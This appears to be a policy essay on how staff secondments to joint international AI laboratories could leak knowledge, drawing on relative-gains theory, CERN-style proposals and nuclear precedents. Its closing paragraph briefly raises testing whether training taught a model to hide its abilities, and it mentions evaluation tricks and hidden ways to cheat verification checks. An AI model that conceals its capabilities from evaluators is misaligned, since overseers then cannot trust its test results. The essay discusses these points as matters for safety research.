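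*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global project as one way to end an international halt on AI development, while everyone outside the project remains under restrictions. It notes that this might take unprecedented coordination and that the project could become powerful compared with any single member. If the agreement required a particular state to take part before the halt could end, that state could prolong the halt by staying out, or presumably by joining but not sending capable researchers.

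### Allies on American soil

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Members might include Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They would share the cost of the computing clusters, possibly hundreds of billions of dollars. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would run their physical, computer and personnel security.

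Americans would therefore decide whether to admit the people allies chose to send. Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions too, after consulting its allies. He compares the arrangement with the F-35 fighter program, which sorted its foreign partners into three tiers. A partner's tier reflected how much it paid, how much technology it received, which contracts its companies could bid for and how soon it got aircraft. If a joint AI project worked this way, researchers from a small contributor might see much less than those from a large one, roughly as Indonesia's engineers did on the KF-21.

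Belfield rates such a project as less secure than a purely American one but more secure than a private company, and names Klaus Fuchs as the example that worries people in this debate. He argues that the United States already shares sensitive intelligence and weapons technology with close allies. That is a fair precedent for vetting people and guarding documents, but an ally can receive intelligence without learning how to run the agency that collected it.

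The allies also have some bargaining power. Belfield suggests that if the United States excluded them, they might build a rival project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He considers this a distant second best for them. A rival project would become more realistic after a few years of partnership, because the allies would have staff who had worked on a frontier model. An American official might therefore worry that even friendly secondees would take home experience that strengthened the allies' position in the next renegotiation.

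### Return home as a benefit

European advocates, by contrast, usually see returning researchers as a benefit. In Science|Business, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, board members of the research confederation CAIRNE, list six reasons for CERN's success. One is that it brings scientists together for a while, "after which they return to their home institutions, research groups and companies". They call this a very effective way to transfer knowledge and say it benefits all the member states.

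Sharing staff is fairly easy at CERN because it studies particle physics, as Dubna did, and publishes its results. A laboratory that trains frontier models would produce knowledge that companies and armies could use almost immediately, so its members would probably worry more about who took it home.

The most detailed European plans deal with this by setting different levels of security for different work. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), written for a Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, proposes two tiers based on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, on which level 1 stops amateurs and level 5 might stop the most capable states. Most research would be in an open tier at levels 1 and 2. Models with dangerous abilities and sensitive security work would be in an upper tier at levels 3 and 4, where staff would face occasional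 integrity tests and a program for detecting insiders who leak. New members from outside the European Union could join the lower tier easily, but to join the upper tier they would have to meet strict standards of computer security, and perhaps of the rule of law and political freedom.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out who would do what. Universities and companies across Europe would carry out most of the open research in their own buildings. The institution's own employees would do nearly all the work in the closed upper tier, with very little outside collaboration. Fewer people would therefore have sensitive knowledge to take home, but the knowledge that returnees brought back to their countries would mostly concern subjects that CERN for AI was willing to publish anyway. Programs would last five to seven years, so even the closed teams would eventually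 break up.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of countries that have AI expertise but cannot afford frontier work alone. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues hope to "call home" many of them, but the figure does not show how many would move. Those who did would take skills out of American laboratories, so the United States would have the most reason to object, though it would not be a member.

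Abecassis and colleagues treat spillover as an advantage. They expect the partnership to strengthen each member's AI industry even if it never reaches the frontier. They also point out that AI developers rely on trade secrets more than patents, so the members would need an agreement on sharing the secrets they developed together. The memo sets no rule for staff who leave. That omission may be reasonable among friendly countries of similar strength, but their companies would still compete, as SEMATECH's member companies did.

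A project can also avoid most secondment by keeping staff at their own institutions. AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition* reports on a project testing whether institutions in several countries can develop a frontier-scale model together without a central laboratory. The participants include groups from Switzerland, India, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. They would have fewer chances to learn from one another in person, which would limit both leaks and the benefits that Hoos and Irgens describe.

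None of these partnerships would include both of the leading AI powers, the United States and China. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, argue that both countries would do best by jointly backing the world's best AI laboratory. The theory of relative gains helps explain why the two governments might refuse even if they agreed that both countries would benefit.

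### The arithmetic of relative gains

The political scientist Joseph Grieco put the argument into a short formula in 1988:

U = V − k(W − V)

U is how much a state values an agreement, and the state refuses if U is negative. V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's, and k is how much the state cares about the difference between the two gains. Grieco thought k was always above zero but varied with the relationship, and was higher for an old enemy than for an ally.

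Suppose, purely for illustration, that a joint AI laboratory would bring the leading country's home program forward by 4 months and its rival's by 10. The laboratory is then worth 4 − 6k to the leader, which is negative if k exceeds 2/3. A leader with a k of 0.8 would turn down a gain of 4 months to stop its rival from gaining 10.

Now suppose compartmentalisation reduces the gains to 3 months for the leader and 6 for the rival. The leader's value becomes 3 − 3k, so it refuses only if k exceeds 1. Both countries learn less, but the leader with a k of 0.8 now agrees.

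| Weight on the gap (k) | Leader's value, open laboratory | Leader's value, compartmentalised laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | −3.2 | −0.6 |

A leader that hardly worries about its partner, with k below 1/3, should therefore prefer the open laboratory. The two arrangements are equally good for it when k is 1/3. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it would accept either but prefer compartments, and between 2/3 and 1 it would join only if the laboratory had compartments.

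Compartments make an agreement more acceptable to the leader only if they reduce the rival's gain by a larger proportion than the leader's own. The leader refuses when k is greater than V ÷ (W − V), where V is its own gain and W is the rival's. If the rules halved both gains, from 4 and 10 months to 2 and 5, the limit would still be 2/3, and the leader would have given up 2 months without making the agreement more acceptable.

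The rival gains more than the leader, so any concern about relative gains makes the deal more attractive to it. Compartments only make the rival worse off, and it may respond by paying less, as Indonesia did when it doubted what its engineers were learning, or by refusing to join.

The formula requires both governments to know V and W in advance, but they can't when the gains depend on what secondees learn. A nervous government will probably assume that the rival's secondees will learn more than its own, which affects its decision in the same way as a larger k.

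### Replies from Snidal and Powell

In 1991 Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter much less when there are many states. If there are only two, a state falls behind by whatever its rival gains over it, but if there are many, a state that refuses to cooperate also falls behind those that cooperate without it.

A simplified example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the leader cares equally about ten other members and compares its own gain of 4 months with their average gain. If the rival gains 10 months and the other nine gain 4 each, the average is 4.6. The gap shrinks from 6 months to 0.6, so the leader refuses only if k exceeds about 6.7. These numbers are also illustrative.

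Abecassis and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States controlled about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. An American government is therefore likely to compare itself mainly with China, however many small countries join a laboratory. Snidal's argument that states worry less about relative gains when more of them cooperate is more convincing for a partnership of middle-sized countries than for a laboratory that includes both the United States and China. Adding members also means that secondees return to more countries, which is a security problem even if no single country gains much.

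Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, argued that a state cares about a rival's larger gains mainly because the rival might use them to attack it. In his account, if the attacker would lose too much in a war for it to be worthwhile, the rival cannot turn a relative gain into a threat, and both states can cooperate for the absolute benefits. Cooperation becomes much harder when force is a realistic option.

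Powell's argument implies that k should depend on what the secondees learn as well as on who they are. A rival could use a better method for finding software flaws to break into another country's networks within weeks, but a better method for checking how much computing power a laboratory has used would be hard to turn into a weapon. The same two governments could reasonably share staff for research on checking computing use and refuse to share them for research on software flaws.

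Nuclear weapons make a war between the United States and China extremely destructive, which should help cooperation by Powell's reasoning. But governments worry that AI could make some attacks cheaper, especially on computer networks. A rival can also use a relative gain to win markets without fighting. I expect these fears to keep k well above zero for frontier AI, though nobody has measured it.

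### Sending and admitting

A government that sends a researcher to a joint laboratory takes different risks from one that hosts a researcher. The sending government loses the researcher's work during the secondment, and the researcher may reveal what the home program is doing or may not return. A researcher who does return brings back new knowledge. The host government gets the researcher's work and ideas immediately, but does not control what the researcher does after leaving.

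A program that is behind will usually be more eager to send researchers than to admit them, because it has much to learn, though it may also fear that its best people will stay abroad. A leading program has more reason to turn visitors away. In the wartime nuclear dispute, the United States excluded French and British staff when it was ahead, while Britain pressed for access. China now restricts the travel of leading AI researchers even though its public models are a few months behind, perhaps because it expects the losses from defections and leaks to outweigh what its researchers would learn.

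If the United States and China shared a laboratory, each government would have to let its own staff go and accept the other's. Refusing any of these four permissions would stop the exchange or make it one-sided. Both countries currently restrict movement in ways that would interfere. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest building the laboratory in a neutral country. Neither rival would then need to issue visas to the other's staff, but the Chinese travel controls and American worries about what Chinese researchers learned there would remain.

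A member can also agree to second staff but send weaker researchers, or tell good ones to say little, as happened in the American consortia. Rules on who may enter do not prevent this. A joint laboratory would need some way to reject unsuitable nominees, but members might then suspect that it had rejected their nominees because of nationality.

### Keeping secondees to one task

Compartmentalisation is the most common remedy in these plans. It works best when it closes off subjects that the leading state already understands and its rival does not, since the leader then loses little. The Quebec Agreement similarly limited exchange to people who worked on the same subjects. But the rival will notice this pattern and may ask why it should pay for a laboratory that excludes it from the most useful work.

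AI research is also hard to divide among staff. When a large training run goes wrong, the fault may be in the data, the code or the chips, so the engineers looking for it need to see all three. If each engineer is allowed to see only one, the team will take longer to find the fault and its members will learn less about finding faults. This restriction protects the host's know-how but hinders work on the model they are all paying for.

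AI agents make the division harder to enforce. If secondees can use an internal model that can read all the laboratory's code and experimental results, they could ask it about subjects that their human colleagues must not discuss with them. The laboratory would have to restrict what the model can access for each user, just as it would restrict what a person can access.

Strict personnel security also has drawbacks. Belfield describes windowless rooms, rules requiring permission to travel to conferences, and vetting that covers an employee's finances, drug use and sex life. Some government sites accept only citizens, or only people without close friends or relatives in hostile states. He thinks such rules would make it much harder to recruit and keep AI researchers and would slow their work. The rules would also exclude many of the foreign secondees for whom members set up the laboratory.

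Companies cannot easily impose all of this themselves, because American law forbids them from discriminating against non-citizens unless the government requires it. Gekker and colleagues recommend that the US government help AI companies obtain security clearances for their sites, and support clearance-like systems for laboratories that do no classified work. A joint laboratory would need a similar system that all its members recognised. Each country might still insist on checking everyone again, because the United States stopped trusting Britain's vetting after the Fuchs case.

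Secrecy can also mislead the governments it is meant to protect. Belfield argues that compartmentalisation contributed to Cold War panics in which the United States wrongly believed it was behind in bombers and missiles. If few people are allowed to see how a rival's secondees spend their time, officials at home may greatly overestimate how much the secondees are learning.

### Waiting periods and permanent staff

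A *cooling-off period* makes a returning secondee wait before working for a competitor. Like the non-compete clauses that AI companies use, it protects judgment and contacts less well than details that go out of date, such as the settings of the laboratory's current model.

Home employers also want their secondees back at work, so fewer would send anyone if the rule kept secondees out of AI for another year. But if the rule let secondees teach or give general advice during that year, they could pass on much of what they knew without using a computer.

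To enforce the rule, a joint laboratory would depend on the courts of the secondee's own country, whose government might have benefited from the breach. Members could agree to inspect one another's AI projects for former staff, but an inspector could not easily tell whether a returnee was advising a project informally.

The laboratory could instead employ permanent international staff with no home program to return to. This would end the regular flow of people back to rival countries and let teams build up experience, but it would also remove what Hoos and Irgens regard as one of the main benefits. A small country might hesitate to give up its best researchers for good, especially to a laboratory in a richer one.

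Permanent contracts might not keep people for long. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), the founders of Anthropic had left OpenAI after two to four years, and the founders of Thinking Machines Lab, another American AI company, after an average of about three to four. Founders are more restless than most employees, so ordinary staff may stay longer. Even so, a permanent job might last only a year or two longer than a normal secondment.

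Higher pay would be affordable. Juijn and colleagues budget for 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year each, or €4.5 billion over three years. Doubling every salary would add about 14 percent to their total budget of €31.5 billion, most of which goes on chips and buildings. Doubled salaries might still not keep the most sought-after researchers, to whom companies offer shares worth millions, and would matter little to someone whose government had ordered them home.

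### Equal exchange

If both countries gain the same amount, W − V is zero and a state's concern about relative gains no longer affects its decision. Negotiators might therefore try to make exchanges equal, for example by having each side send twenty researchers for two years.

If two states exchange equal numbers of researchers, the one with the weaker program will usually learn more because it has more to learn. The state with the stronger program could ask to send more researchers than it admits, but that would not help if they had little to learn from the other side.

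The weaker country could compensate the leader for the difference. In the example with gains of 4 and 10 months, suppose the rival gave the leader something that set the rival back by the equivalent of 3 months and moved the leader forward by 3. Both would then gain 7 months, and the leader would agree whatever its k. The rival might offer computing power, energy or data. Cash would work less well if the leader was rich and worried about security, because it would not make up for a military disadvantage. The F-35 tiers are a rougher version of this bargain, since partners who pay more receive more technology.

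Exchange should be easiest between programs that are nearly level, because neither has much catching up to do. The United States refused to share weapons designs with Britain in 1946 but did so in 1958, after both had built hydrogen bombs. Chinese and American AI models are now fairly close by public measures. But when programs are this close, a small gain could change which country is ahead. A government that believes the first country to reach some level of AI will win a lasting advantage would care a great deal about gaining or losing a month or two.

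### Working only on safety

The members could also limit the joint work to AI safety and leave frontier development to their home programs, but safety research can still help build stronger models. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models more useful as well as better behaved.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues examined four areas of research in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). For each, they asked whether cooperation might advance AI in general, help a rival more than oneself, expose other secrets or give someone a chance to do harm. They concluded that verification and shared protocols would be easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations.

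| Area | What could leak or go wrong | A safer way to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems or chips | Details of hardware and data-centre security, or a hidden way to cheat the checks | Check only agreed facts, and develop the tools in public |
| Protocols: writing down shared standards and good practice | Little, if everyone already has the knowledge | Leave out national security topics |
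| Infrastructure: shared software and computing power | Tools that also help to build stronger models | Share general software for testing |
| Evaluations: measuring what models can do | Ways to bring out a model's full ability, or knowledge of cyberattacks and weapons | Study how reliable tests are, or test for bias and falsehoods |

Evaluations are risky partly because some of the most useful tricks are short enough for a secondee to take home in a single sentence. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Developers later built the idea into their systems.

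Verification is a promising subject for joint work because both sides need to trust the result. If one country designed the whole system for checking compliance with an AI treaty, the other would suspect that it contained a way to cheat. Designing it together lets each side look for such flaws, though a dishonest partner could also insert one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders who find faults in it.

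The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a good precedent from nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union tested ways to measure the size of underground nuclear explosions, and each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the experiment as evidence that rivals can develop verification methods together while they compete over weapons. The visiting scientists no doubt learned something about how the other side ran its tests, but both governments had agreed in advance on what the visitors could measure.

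The topics in the table are safe only if the secondees keep to them. A researcher who goes to a frontier laboratory to work on verification will also hear which training runs have failed and which colleagues have moved to a new project. The managers of Livermore's bomb-design experiment worried that even a raised eyebrow might tell their beginners too much. A separate building, away from the teams that train the models, would reduce this risk and would do little to hinder research on protocols or much of the research on verification.

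Limiting a joint laboratory to old models would hinder research that needs the newest ones, because the visitors might develop tests that missed the abilities of the host's latest system. The host could let them send questions to a new model without showing them its weights or how it was made, which would be enough for some tests. For others, such as finding out whether training had taught a model to hide what it can do, the visitors would probably need to know a good deal about the training.
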